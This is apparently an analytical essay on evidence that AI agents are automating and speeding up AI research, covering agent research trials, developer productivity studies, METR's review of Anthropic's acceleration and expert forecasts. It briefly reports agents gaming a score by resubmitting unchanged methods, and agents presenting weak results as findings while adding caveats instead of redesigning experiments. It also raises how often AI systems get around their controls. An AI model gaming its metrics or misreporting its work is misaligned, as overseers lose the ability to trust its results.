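The agents did all the engineering. They reviewed the literature, repaired faulty machines, ran hundreds of experiments and produced complete papers. Before the runs, 9 of 11 collaborators expected them to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve. The original authors noted that the agents' first hypotheses resembled their own early ideas.

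Even so, the authors rejected both papers, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. The agents had dropped their most ambitious hypotheses after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data, then presented weak negative results as findings. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five hours. David Africa, one of the graders, wrote that its hypotheses "grew narrower and less interesting as it discarded each one". AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same faults during the work, but the agents responded by adding caveats instead of redesigning the experiments. Both agents left more than half of their model credit unspent.

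Kirgis and colleagues repeated the second question with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, running in OpenAI's own software, to check whether their setup had caused the earlier problems. This agent found a better dataset and spent the whole $3,000 in just over two days, but it repeated most of the same mistakes and contributed nothing original.

Two failures alone are weak evidence of a low success rate. Agents that could write an acceptable paper on half of such questions would still fail twice in a row 25% of the time, compared with about 90% for agents that could do so on one question in twenty. The likelihood ratio in favour of the lower rate is only 3.6. Twelve collaborators had given a median probability of 30% for a "weak accept" or better, and at that rate two failures in a row would happen about half the time.

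The logs are more informative than the count because they show where the work went wrong, and the failures were much alike. But the study has no human comparison group, so nobody knows how a skilled researcher new to the question would have done in six days. The original authors spent much longer on their papers. The graders also knew that an AI had written the papers and may have preferred their own approach. Kirgis and colleagues disclose that some of the core team are known for doubting that recursive self-improvement will soon lead to runaway superintelligence. The core team includes Kapoor and Narayanan, who wrote *AI as Normal Technology*.

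The biggest uncertainty is how relevant the findings are to work at leading AI companies. Kirgis and colleagues say they don't know how much of that work requires open-ended research of this kind and how much consists of raising a score on a predefined metric.

### Automated researchers with a score to raise

The same model did much better on the second kind of work. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) used Claude Opus 4.8 agents to correct ten kinds of unwanted behaviour in small language models, including deception, sycophancy and compliance with harmful requests. For each behaviour, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed training methods, tested each one in a run of about 30 minutes on a single processor, and shared the results.

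The agents tried to raise a single number, the geometric mean of a method's results on three to five benchmarks. For each benchmark, Chen and colleagues calculated how much of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score the method had closed. Raising a score from 60% to 80%, for example, closes half the gap. A method scored zero overall if even one benchmark score did not improve. Chen and colleagues also disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's general abilities.

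The agents' best methods reduced all ten unwanted behaviours. The gains carried over to a benchmark the agents had never seen and to models up to 4.7 times as large. Chen and colleagues also asked 28 experienced safety researchers for ideas on seven of the ten behaviours and gave them up to eight hours each. On all seven, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, after an average of 6.4 hours.

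Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct comparison. The human researchers submitted ideas and never saw how they performed, while the agents could revise theirs repeatedly. The agents' result was also the best of roughly 150 scored methods, and the best of many noisy scores is partly luck. If all the methods were equally good and their scores varied by chance with a standard deviation of two points, the best of 150 would look about five points better than it was. The researchers supplied 30 ideas, about four for each behaviour, and the best of four would look only two points better. On three of the seven behaviours, no human idea improved every benchmark while preserving the model's general abilities, so beating the best human idea means less there.

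A fairer comparison in the same study tested the value of human direction. Thirty runs began from a researcher's idea and thirty from a direction the agents chose, with everything else the same. Both sets did about equally well, so agents may need little human guidance once people have built a good measure of success. People still chose and checked the benchmarks. Of the methods, 2.4% involved cheating, mostly by resubmitting an unchanged method in the hope of a lucky score.

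In a further test, Claude Sonnet 5 wrote training data for an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours, the resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten behaviours, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is a small example of an AI improving a stronger one, though only on the behaviours the audit measured. Two of the study's three authors are affiliated with Anthropic.

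The agents in both studies ran on Opus 4.8, so a difference between models can't explain why one set succeeded and the other failed. The most likely explanation is that Chen's agents received a trustworthy score after every attempt, while Kirgis's agents had to judge for themselves whether a result was worth having. Time and the size of the experiments also differed, so the comparison is only suggestive.

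### More code, but few more releases

Field studies cover far more people, but they don't assign AI to them at random. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests per engineer within a year. A pull request is a set of proposed code changes that colleagues can review before it is merged into the main program.

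Active developers averaged 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. Some of that rise had other causes, so He and colleagues compared each developer before and after taking up AI, and removed changes that affected the whole company in a given month. Their preferred estimate is that AI use at its April 2026 level multiplied output by 1.46. Two stricter methods gave average increases of 14% and 18% after adoption, neither statistically significant at the 5% level. He and colleagues argue that these methods understate an effect that grows with experience. They also consider the company an unusually favourable case because it didn't limit developers' use of AI tools.

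The extra code had to pass through review. The load on each reviewer doubled, and the share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while automated reviews became far more common. The share of changes that the company reversed did not rise, which is evidence against a sudden drop in quality but weaker evidence against faults that take a long time to appear.

Something similar may be happening in AI developers' own public code. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) found traces of AI use in 17% of pull requests by the end of the period it covered. People typically reviewed a smaller share of these than of other pull requests, by a median of eight percentage points, but the difference disappeared when the analysis weighted the figures by contributor.

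In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) tracked output from lines of code through to finished software. They studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, where programmers store and share code, and matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier. The figures below show output after developers adopted all three generations of tools, from autocomplete to agents that work on their own.

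| Output | Compared with no AI tools |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 times |
| Files changed | 3.9 times |
| Commits (saved sets of changes) | 2.8 times |
| Pull requests | 2.5 times |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 times |
| Releases (finished versions) | 1.3 times |

Coding activity, measured in commits, rose by 180% and releases by 30%. Demirer and colleagues attribute the smaller rise in releases to the fact that people still review, combine and launch the work. In the four app marketplaces they studied, the number of new apps grew but total use of new apps did not. The study doesn't establish whether the additional apps were poor or users had yet to discover them. It also leaves out software that companies build for internal use, which would include most of the code behind AI research.

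The amount of code written by AI is an even worse guide to AI's effect on output. *Who is using AI to code?* (2026) analysed more than 30 million commits and estimated that AI wrote 29% of new Python functions in the United States but had raised output by only 3.6%.

### Amdahl's law

Computer engineers use Amdahl's law to calculate how much faster a program runs when only part of it speeds up. If a share *p* of the original time becomes *s* times faster,

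overall speedup = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*).

If 70% of a 100-hour job becomes ten times faster, that part takes 7 hours and the rest still takes 30. The whole job becomes about 2.7 times faster (100/37). Even if the 70% took no time, the whole job would be only about 3.3 times faster.

The same calculation applies to whole projects. In the 100-day project described earlier, people worked for 60 days and waited 40 days for training runs. If their part becomes 2.7 times faster, the project takes 62 days. A tenfold speedup on most of a researcher's tasks therefore makes the project only 1.6 times as fast, before allowing for any increase in the difficulty of the next discovery. To estimate the acceleration of a field, a forecaster needs to know how long each stage takes and which stages AI doesn't speed up.

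In practice, people do more of whatever tasks become faster, whereas Amdahl's law assumes that their mix of tasks stays the same. METR (2026) illustrates this with an engineer who spends four hours a day writing documents and four writing pull requests, with each document or pull request taking an hour. AI then makes pull requests twice as fast. The old day's work now takes six hours instead of eight, an uplift of 1.33, as Amdahl's law predicts. If the engineer keeps dividing the day equally, the new day produces four documents and eight pull requests, which would have taken 12 hours without AI, an uplift of 1.5. The gain in value lies between the two, because the engineer chose to write the additional pull requests only once they took less time.

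The gap between measures of uplift widens as AI gets better. In METR's example, if pull requests used to take five hours each and now take one, the same person using the same tool has an uplift of 1.67 on the old tasks, 2.24 in value and 3 on the new tasks. People who report that AI makes them three times as fast may be thinking of tasks they wouldn't otherwise have done.

Survey answers fit this pattern. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers in early 2026. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the gain in value ranged from 1.4 to 2 times, depending on the question's wording. METR's own staff, who knew about the 2025 trial, gave the lowest estimates of any group. Counts of output need a similar discount. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in merged code, from which METR's Thomas Kwa infers that individual uplift there is above a factor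 of 2.

The law also assumes that one kind of work cannot replace another at all, meaning that the elasticity of substitution is zero. Demirer and colleagues estimate an elasticity of 0.25 between AI output at one stage and human effort at the next. Using that value in the formula from the previous section, and assuming both inputs are equally important at the start, an unlimited supply of AI work would raise a stage's output by only 26%. People who expect full research automation predict that AI will also take over the later stages, which would raise this limit.

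### How far the results reach and how long they last

Kirgis's and Chen's studies each test the automation claim directly on one kind of research. The trials and field studies provide partial evidence on the acceleration claim, because they measure how AI changes the output of a person or a company. None of them measures whether AI capabilities improve faster as a result, which would require comparison with a second AI field that had no AI tools, and no such field exists. Demirer's study comes closest to measuring final output, but it measures releases of ordinary software. These study designs test almost nothing about the institutional claim, apart from the change in how one company reviews its code.

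All these results also become outdated quickly. If the time horizon doubles every four months, a study with eight-month-old data describes models with a quarter of the current horizon. METR's second trial was six months old when METR reported its first results, and Kirgis and colleagues were planning tests of newer models when they published. Failures become outdated sooner than successes, because a later model may well succeed where Opus 4.8 failed but is unlikely to lose an ability Opus 4.8 had. The rejection of two papers in 2026 is therefore weak evidence about 2028, while Chen's result is probably a lower bound on what agents will be able to do on tasks with a fixed score.

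The ratio between effects at different stages of work seems to be more stable than the size of any one effect. In Demirer's data, autocomplete raised commits by 36% and releases by 10%, while all three generations of tools together raised commits by 180% and releases by 30%. The effect on commits grew fivefold, but releases rose less than a third as much as commits in both cases. Relying on the 36% to forecast the effect of the next generation of tools would have led to a large error, but a forecaster could have correctly predicted that most of the gain in commits would not carry through to releases.

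## Evidence from inside the AI companies

Trials and field studies measure what AI adds to the output of a person or a team. To find out whether models are improving faster, and whether AI is the cause, a forecaster needs facts that only the AI companies have, such as when they finished each model, how much computing power they used for it, and which parts of the work they left to AI.

The public record also lags behind what companies have built. Outsiders usually date a model from its release, but staff may have used it for months by then, and companies never release some models at all. When METR investigated Anthropic in autumn 2026, the company had three unreleased models that had finished training between July and October, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards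 Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement) that one could argue from the public models alone that Claude Mythos Preview was a single step up and that the pace otherwise stayed the same, but he thinks this argument fails once the internal models are included.

### What an outsider would need

The following data would let an outsider test the automation and acceleration claims at a given company.

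| Data | What they would show |
|---|---|
| Test scores of all models, released or not, dated from their first wide use inside the company | Whether capabilities are improving faster than before |
| Computing power used for training, for experiments and for running AI researchers | Whether extra hardware explains the improvement |
| Research spending on computing compared with spending on staff | How far the company is replacing people's work with machines' work |
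| How researchers divide their hours between coding, planning, waiting and checking | Which tasks would hold up the rest |
| The share of tasks that AI completes, weighted by how long they used to take people | The extent of research automation |
| Trials in which similar teams work with and without AI | How much AI adds |
| How much of AI's work people check, and how often AI systems get around their controls | Whether people can still oversee the research |

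Most of these figures are ambiguous on their own. If a company used to spend as much on researchers as on computing and now spends four times as much on computing as on researchers, it may have automated a lot of research, or it may only be training larger models. Data on how researchers spend their hours would help tell the two apart, because automation should reduce the time they spend on tasks AI has taken over.

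AI companies already collect much of this evidence. According to Mowshowitz, the data Anthropic gave METR included scores for internal models, training compute, headcount, code output, spending on AI agents over time, and staff surveys by team. Outsiders mostly get the few figures a company chooses to publish.

### The companies' own figures

Anthropic measures research automation directly with its R&D Automation Index, described in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*. The index runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI does the work fully autonomously. At AL4, which Anthropic calls "leads", Claude can complete most of a task from start to finish after a high-level prompt, with people overseeing it. The share of measured work at AL4 rose from less than 1% in February 2026 to 26% in August. AI was at least a collaborator in more than 90%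 of the work, and no area had reached AL5.

Two measurements are compatible with very different projections. If the share at AL4 keeps gaining 25 percentage points every six months, it will reach 51% in February 2027 and 76% that August. If it follows an S-curve, on which the odds grow by the same factor every six months, it will be above 90% by February 2027. Benjamin Todd, quoted by Mowshowitz, extrapolates that Claude will lead Anthropic's research by mid-2027 and plausibly do nearly all of it by the end of that year. All of these projections assume that the remaining tasks are about as easy to automate as the first quarter of tasks, which is doubtful if the easiest were automated first.

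The index also measures automation rather than acceleration. If it counted hours of work, and AI reduced the time for every AL4 task to zero, Amdahl's law implies that research would be 1/0.74, or about 1.35, times as fast. Any larger speedup would have to come from the tasks on which AI only assists. Anthropic acknowledges that the industry has no standard method for such measurements, and that letting AI systems evaluate AI-generated work is risky.

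Anthropic's figures on code are more dramatic and harder to interpret. *When AI builds itself* (June 2026) reports that Claude wrote more than 80% of the code Anthropic merged in May, up from low single digits before February 2025. The GitHub data showed that AI can write a large share of the code while adding little to total output, so the volume of code is a better guide than Claude's share. The amount of code merged per day rose eightfold between 2021–2024 and the second quarter of 2026, from which Kwa (2026) infers a more than twofold uplift.

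For example, if coding is a third of the work and the elasticity of substitution is 1, a researcher who produces eight times as much code is 8^(1/3), or 2, times as productive. But if half of the new code is padding, the useful volume has grown only fourfold, and the researcher is about 1.6 times as productive. Kwa assumes that a line of code has the same quality and verbosity as before, and he notes that others at METR disagree with his assumptions and his conclusion.

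In September 2026, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", which it defines as a system that does well-defined research tasks that would take a skilled researcher a few days, under human direction. Its next goal is an automated AI researcher by March 2028. OpenAI both wrote the definition of an intern and judged whether its system met it. Its own data on real tasks suggest caution about the label, since its agents' estimated success rate on tasks of four to eight hours was still only 35% in October.

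### A sound conclusion from weak evidence

Companies also publish arguments about what their internal data imply. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any less capable Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research in any field. METR (2026) reviewed this argument in May, with access to some unpublished material. It agreed with the conclusion but found the evidence inadequate.

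Anthropic cited a survey of how its staff used the model. METR thought the answers were weak evidence about the overall risk, because the sample was too small, the response options were too coarse and the framing was poor. Anthropic also counted one missing answer as a negative one. Earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get calibrated answers to such questions. METR's other main criticism was that the argument left out the possibility of AI substantially accelerating research before automating all of it.

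The size of the sample matters. If a hypothetical company asked 20 researchers whether a model could replace a junior colleague and all of them said no, up to 14% of its whole research staff might still say yes (at the usual 95% confidence level). If it asked 200 and all said no, the limit would be 1.5%.

METR wrote that it would probably have disagreed with Anthropic based on the report alone. It agreed because of evidence that emerged after the model's release. METR's own evaluations indicated that Opus 4.6 could not do research in key fields, and nobody had publicly reported that the model had automated such a field.

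Anthropic's claim was therefore probably true, but the report did not justify it. This difference matters most to a forecaster when the next model arrives. Suppose the survey had an 80% chance of a reassuring result if the risk was low and a 65% chance if it was high. The likelihood ratio would be about 1.2, so a reassuring result should hardly change anyone's mind, even if Anthropic was right about Opus 4.6. A company that repeated the survey for a more dangerous model would probably get another reassuring result. This was a practical concern by May, since Anthropic already had a more capable model, Mythos Preview, which METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026) expressly excludes.

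METR recommended larger surveys with more granular answers and a different framing, and asked Anthropic to report other evidence that would reveal progress earlier. METR had much more evidence for its next investigation.

### Eleven weeks at Anthropic

METR worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October 2026 to find out whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, how much of any acceleration was due to AI, and whether some bottleneck would soon stop it. It published its findings on 5 November as *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). The work took the equivalent of about two and a half full-time staff, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

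METR also received figures on how efficiently Anthropic trains its models, internal forecasts of a future model's results, and documents on research that AI had done autonomously. It held about 15 interviews with key staff, which did not cover particularly sensitive topics. Two Anthropic specialists in measuring acceleration collected data for METR, ran analyses and commented on its work. In a few cases, Anthropic refused to share information it considered too sensitive. Brinsa (2026) points out in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* that METR relied on records and interviews and neither requested nor received access to the unreleased models.

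Its main published measurement uses the AECI, Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capabilities index. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Unreleased models were dated from the day most employees could use them. At the new pace, twelve months bring about as much progress as 23 months did before, or, in METR's words, as much as Anthropic made "between October 2023 and October 2025".

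The unreleased models raised the estimate. Anthropic had reported an acceleration of 1.7 in the system card it published with Claude Haiku 5.5. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) attributes the difference to METR's newer data.

Most of METR's team also concluded, from everything they had seen, that by October 2026 Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. They would not have been surprised if the true figure were near 1.3 or 3 times as fast. METR had not expected this result. It had reasoned that ideas get harder to find and that progress depends on growing computing power, so a marked acceleration would probably require a remarkable increase in some other input.

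### A bend in the line or a single jump

The confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 understates the uncertainty because, as Brinsa explains, it covers only the error in each model's score and not the choice of which models to include. The estimate also depends on the choice of scale. When METR varied its assumption about how task difficulty is distributed, the estimate ranged from 1.1 to 2.9, and most versions fitted the data about equally well. This is the problem with units of capability that Lewis identified. It matters here because an estimate of 1.1 would leave almost nothing to explain.

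The result also depends on which developers' models are included. Bot Mutiny reports that METR got only 1.4 when it included models from all developers. METR suggests that Anthropic's earlier rate of progress may have been unusually low, so that part of the acceleration was catching up. If that rate was too low by about a quarter, this would be enough to raise the figure from 1.4 to 1.9. METR also suggests that Anthropic may tune its models less closely to benchmarks than its rivals do, so that comparing them on benchmarks understates Anthropic's progress.

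Ord reached the same estimate by a different method. He argues, as Luisa Rodriguez reports in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*, that Mythos came from a much larger training run, which usually brings a one-off jump in ability. After allowing for that jump, he interprets the scores as showing progress about 1.4 times as fast. This is compatible with METR's finding that growth in training compute had not sped up, because a company whose total computing power grows steadily may still put it into a few very large runs.

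The two readings will become distinguishable as time passes. If progress after October 2025 continued at the old pace apart from a single jump worth 11 months, the first year would contain 23 months of progress, about the same as under a lasting 1.9-fold acceleration. By October 2027, the total would be 35 months with the single jump and 46 with the lasting acceleration. The three unreleased models provide an early test. Brinsa reports that they made a lasting change look more plausible, though they cover only a few months.

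Rodriguez cites two replies to the sceptics. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris says METR did not base its conclusion mainly on the test scores, which are just the part of the analysis that Anthropic left in. The economist Karthik Tadepalli tried to check the result with public data, expecting to cast doubt on it, but ended up convinced. His check is more useful to outsiders because they can repeat it.

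Because the index uses tasks that are easy to check, it could also overstate how much faster Anthropic's models are improving at open-ended work, where Kirgis's agents failed. But METR found signs that growth in the AECI has sometimes understated growth in real-world impact. Rodriguez gives the example of mathematics, where score growth has not sped up much even though AI systems have begun to solve famous open problems.

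### How much of the acceleration is due to AI

METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic's use of computing power was already growing every year before October 2025, so only faster growth could explain a faster pace. This removes the most obvious rival explanation but leaves others, such as hiring, new data or a research breakthrough.

METR guesses that AI caused about 80% of the acceleration in October 2026. It thinks that other causes probably played a large role in late 2025 and that AI's share grew later. Rodriguez adds that hiring or a breakthrough may have started the acceleration but cannot explain why it has lasted. She also sees the timing as evidence for AI's role, because the acceleration began around when Claude became able to write code on its own for hours. But if other causes were important in late 2025, as METR thinks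 likely, this timing is weaker evidence than it looks.

The interviews show how AI could have this effect. According to Brinsa, one researcher told METR that people used to skip some experiments because each idea took a day or two to implement, but now try far more with AI. Another researcher thought hiring was probably the biggest factor. Anthropic's staff did not agree on how much AI contributed. METR heard that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, with some signs that fully autonomous work will soon matter more.

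If AI has an 80% share in doubling the pace of progress, its own effect depends on whether the causes add or multiply. If they add, AI contributes 80 of the 100 percentage points of increase, so AI alone would have made progress 1.8 times as fast. If they multiply, AI alone would have made progress 2^0.8, or 1.74, times as fast, and the other causes alone would have made it 2^0.2, or 1.15, times as fast. The table applies both calculations to the rest of METR's range.

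| Total acceleration | AI's part if the causes add | AI's part if they multiply |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 | 1.24 | 1.23 |
| 1.9 | 1.72 | 1.67 |
| 2 | 1.80 | 1.74 |
| 3 | 2.60 | 2.41 |

The total matters much more than the method of dividing it. The 80% is a subjective estimate. At 50%, AI's part of a doubling would be 1.5 or 1.41, depending on the method.

Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers for themselves. In informal emoji polls on Slack, they reported on average that the most capable internal model made them about 12 times as productive in October, twice what they had reported for Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. METR treated this as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because speeding up individual researchers is not the same as speeding up the whole company.

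The second reason would hold even if the answers were accurate. In the earlier example of a 100-day project with 40 days of waiting, researchers who work 12 times as fast finish in 45 days, which is 2.2 times as fast overall. Researchers who work only 3 times as fast finish in 60 days, which is 1.7 times as fast overall. A twofold acceleration of the whole company therefore can't confirm a particular individual uplift, because it is compatible with almost any large one.

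METR found no evidence of a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or computing power for training or experiments that would prevent further progress in the next 12 months. This finding is relevant to the economic models, in which a shortage of computing power for experiments can halt the loop. But METR revised its view of the bottlenecks several times as it received more detailed information, and it has little confidence in its current view. METR did not publish the analysis because Anthropic redacted it.

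### Anthropic's twofold threshold

Anthropic has tied safety commitments to one of these numbers. Rodriguez describes the threshold as the point at which AI speeds up the company's research enough to make two years of progress in one. By then, Anthropic plans to be monitoring everything that happens in its AI development and to have made its models much harder to steal.

In the public version of its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic acknowledged a considerable speedup from AI but put it below a factor of 2. Brinsa compares this with the private version that METR read, where the central estimate was just below 2. Anthropic thought that estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the company's overall speedup exceeded 2. From figures in the private report, METR calculated that one leading indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. METR suggested that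 "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published alongside the main assessment, that the catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low. But it thought those models had plausibly already crossed the early warning threshold. Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 in September gave a speedup of at least 1.5, according to Mowshowitz. In November, Rodriguez reports, Anthropic declared in an updated filing for its stock-market flotation that the threshold had been crossed. It based this on the current pace and what it expects from its next models, and said it was still evaluating the implications.

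People disagree partly because they count different things. If the threshold of 2 refers to the total pace of progress, METR's best guess equals it. If it refers only to the acceleration that AI causes, the best guess is 1.7 to 1.8, which is below it. For AI's part to reach 2 with its share at 80%, the total would have to be 2.25 or 2.38, depending on how the causes combine.

The uncertainty around the AECI estimate shows how much this choice matters. If we treat its confidence interval as a lopsided bell curve centred on 1.9, the chance that the total acceleration exceeds 2 is about 40%, and the chance that AI alone accounts for a factor of 2 is between 13% and 20%. These estimates ignore uncertainty about the scale and the 80%, as well as everything METR learned from the redacted evidence. Still, they show that the published data in October could not justify confidence that a factor of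 2 had been reached or that it had not.

### Evidence the public cannot see

METR submitted a report of about 100 pages to Anthropic, which had the right to redact any non-public information. Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still publish its main conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had made redactions, and state which findings depended on the redacted evidence. The public version of the report includes a table of the important evidence METR could and could not discuss. METR admits that the public must rely on its judgement far more than is ideal, and that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations.

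Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers. Sam McCandlish, the co-founder responsible for its safety commitments, defended the redactions in a post that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces. He accepted that they make METR's work harder to check, but argued that the details were commercially sensitive and might give others "a roadmap" for going faster, which would worsen the risks that worry METR. He thought Anthropic had made the right decision and said the company was still weighing the pros and cons.

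The safety argument is serious, because publishing a way of using AI that doubles one company's pace could also double its rivals' pace. But the argument applies more to methods than to aggregate results. A chart of some measure of progress over time need not reveal how Anthropic achieved the change, although a rival might learn from it which approaches work. Outsiders can't judge whether Anthropic removed the right material, because they can't see what it removed.

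Anthropic also had money at stake. On 10 November, five days after METR published, it set a price range for its shares that would value the company at up to about $1.02 trillion, according to Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude’s Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026). It had earned $33.2 billion in revenue in nine months and had committed to $900.9 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, interprets the original filing as putting "closing the loop", or recursive self-improvement, at the core of the company's business plan.

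These interests favour different answers. Investors may pay more for a company whose AI is speeding up its research. But crossing the threshold obliges Anthropic to take expensive precautions and exposes it to demands that it slow down, especially after its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September for a slower pace across the industry. The August statement that the factor was below 2 suited Anthropic's interest in avoiding those consequences, and the November filing went against that interest. A reader has reason to want both statements checked, though neither can be dismissed as simple advertising.

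METR's independence helps with this. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* explains that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment from the companies it evaluates, though they give it access and free use of their models. METR kept control of its methods and conclusions, and it reached a conclusion it had not expected. Still, nearly all its data came from Anthropic, and it depends on companies continuing to give it access.

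Evidence is weaker when readers have to take it on trust. Suppose that METR's full evidence would lead a careful analyst to report a twofold acceleration 80% of the time if it were real and 4% of the time if it were not, a likelihood ratio of 20. Now suppose a reader sees a 10% chance that something went wrong, such as data being supplied selectively, that would have produced the same report either way. For that reader, the probability of the report is 82% if the acceleration is real and 13.6% if it isn't, so the ratio falls to 6. Starting from a prior of 10%, someone who could check everything would end up at 69%, while the reader who could not would end up at 40%. If the reader saw a 30% chance that something went wrong, the ratio would be below 3.

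More trustworthy access would therefore increase confidence more than another headline estimate would. A second group could examine the unredacted report under a duty of secrecy, or a legislature could compel disclosure, as some commentators want. McCandlish has promised Anthropic's own analysis of its pace, but that will draw largely on data METR has already seen. Comparable data from OpenAI or Google would add more. It would show whether the acceleration is general or a result of Anthropic's low starting point, and it would be unlikely to contain the same errors as Anthropic's data.

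## Expert judgement and its track record

Outsiders who cannot see a company's data often rely on experts to assess it. Experts can consider things that charts don't record, such as whether the next model seems likely to fix the current one's mistakes. But their forecasts are evidence only if such forecasts tend to come true, which is hard to establish for structural change.

### Ways of asking

Researchers collect expert opinion in several ways, and each design answers a different question.

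| Design | What it can show | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Opinion survey | How views are spread across a field | Respondents may have given the question only a few minutes' thought |
| Interview study | Why people hold their views | Few participants, whose free answers someone must sort into categories |
| Forecasting tournament | Which groups forecast better, and whether argument brings them together | Only the short-range questions resolve soon enough to score |
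| Prediction platform | How a crowd's forecast moves from day to day | Much depends on the small print of each question |
| Named forecaster | How one person's reasoning and dates change over the years | One person, whom readers may know only because the views are striking |

Many tournaments include superforecasters, people with excellent records on short-range questions, mostly about geopolitics. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* estimates that hiring a team of them costs thousands of dollars and takes several weeks. Platforms such as Metaculus are cheaper to consult but cover only a small sample of questions.

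A named forecaster can also make someone else's vague prediction testable. Anthropic predicted "powerful AI" by early 2027. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* defined the term precisely enough that the prediction could be shown to be wrong, described what would have to happen before it came true, and estimated the chance that it would at about 6%.

### What researchers expect of their own field

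For *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026), Field, Douglas and Krueger interviewed 25 researchers in August and September 2025. Eleven worked or had worked at a leading AI company, nine were academics, and the rest came from other firms and nonprofits. The interviewers gave them a definition of an intelligence explosion that required it to eventually continue without people.

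Twenty of the 25 participants named the automation of AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Seventeen described a similar path towards it, in which AI tools first speed up coding, then handle parts of a project under human direction, and finally run whole cycles of research. The participants' predictions diverged after that, and academics were more sceptical of explosive growth than researchers at the leading companies. Company researchers see new models first, so they may be better informed. But people who expect AI to transform the world are also more likely to take a job building it, so the difference doesn't show which group is right.

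The interviews are better evidence of how researchers reason than of how common their views are. Field and colleagues invited 182 researchers, of whom 14% took part, and found ten of the 25 participants through personal contacts and recommendations. If researchers who worry about automation were three times as likely as others to accept, the 80% of participants who worry about it would correspond to only 57% of everyone invited. The counts also depend on how the interviewers classified the answers. In their abstract, Field and colleagues report that 17 of 25 participants expected companies to reserve advanced systems increasingly for internal use, but in their results they report that half of the 20 who clearly addressed the question expected this.

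The numerical forecast closest to the acceleration claim comes from a small pilot study that METR ran in 2025 with the Forecasting Research Institute (FRI). They asked AI experts and superforecasters how likely it was that AI progress would become three times as fast by 2029. The median expert said about 20% and the median superforecaster about 8%. METR's later estimate of a rough doubling at Anthropic is less than a tripling and covers only one company. But such an estimate is more likely if a tripling is coming than if it isn't, so both groups should now give a higher figure.

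FRI also runs a standing panel of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In its *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026), based on a round held in April and May, the median expert gave an 80% chance that most panellists would agree before 2100 that AGI exists. Assuming that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050 and the median superforecaster in 2047. Because these dates are conditional, someone who held both expert medians would give AGI by 2050 only a 40% chance.

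### How the definition moves the date

For FRI's panel, AGI meant AI that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. Taking over AI research is a less demanding milestone, so the panel's median of 2050, like Davidson's figures for AGI, is weak evidence of when AI will reach it.

Small changes in a question's wording can move expert forecasts by decades. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) surveyed 2,778 researchers who had published at leading AI venues. The combined forecast gave a 50% chance by 2047 that machines would be able to do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. For full automation of every occupation to be possible, the 50% date was 2116.

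An occupation consists of tasks, so machines that can do every task can do every occupation. The date forecast for every occupation should therefore be no later than the date for every task, yet it was 69 years later. Perhaps respondents thought of software when asked about tasks and of surgeons when asked about occupations. Whatever the reason, at least one of the dates cannot be a considered forecast. Mowshowitz also points out in *AI Impacts Survey* that "every task" is a very demanding standard, since it includes physical work.

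The combined forecast date for all tasks also changed quickly, from 2060 in the 2022 survey to 2047 in the survey fourteen months later. AI Impacts, which ran both surveys, found that individual respondents disagreed a great deal.

The interview study has a similar problem. Field and colleagues asked about AI systems able to "meaningfully contribute" to the development of leading models, having broadened a stricter definition that required systems able to replace any remote research worker at a leading company. A researcher in 2025 could reasonably have said that systems meeting the broader definition already existed and that systems meeting the stricter one were decades away.

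### Past predictions of AI

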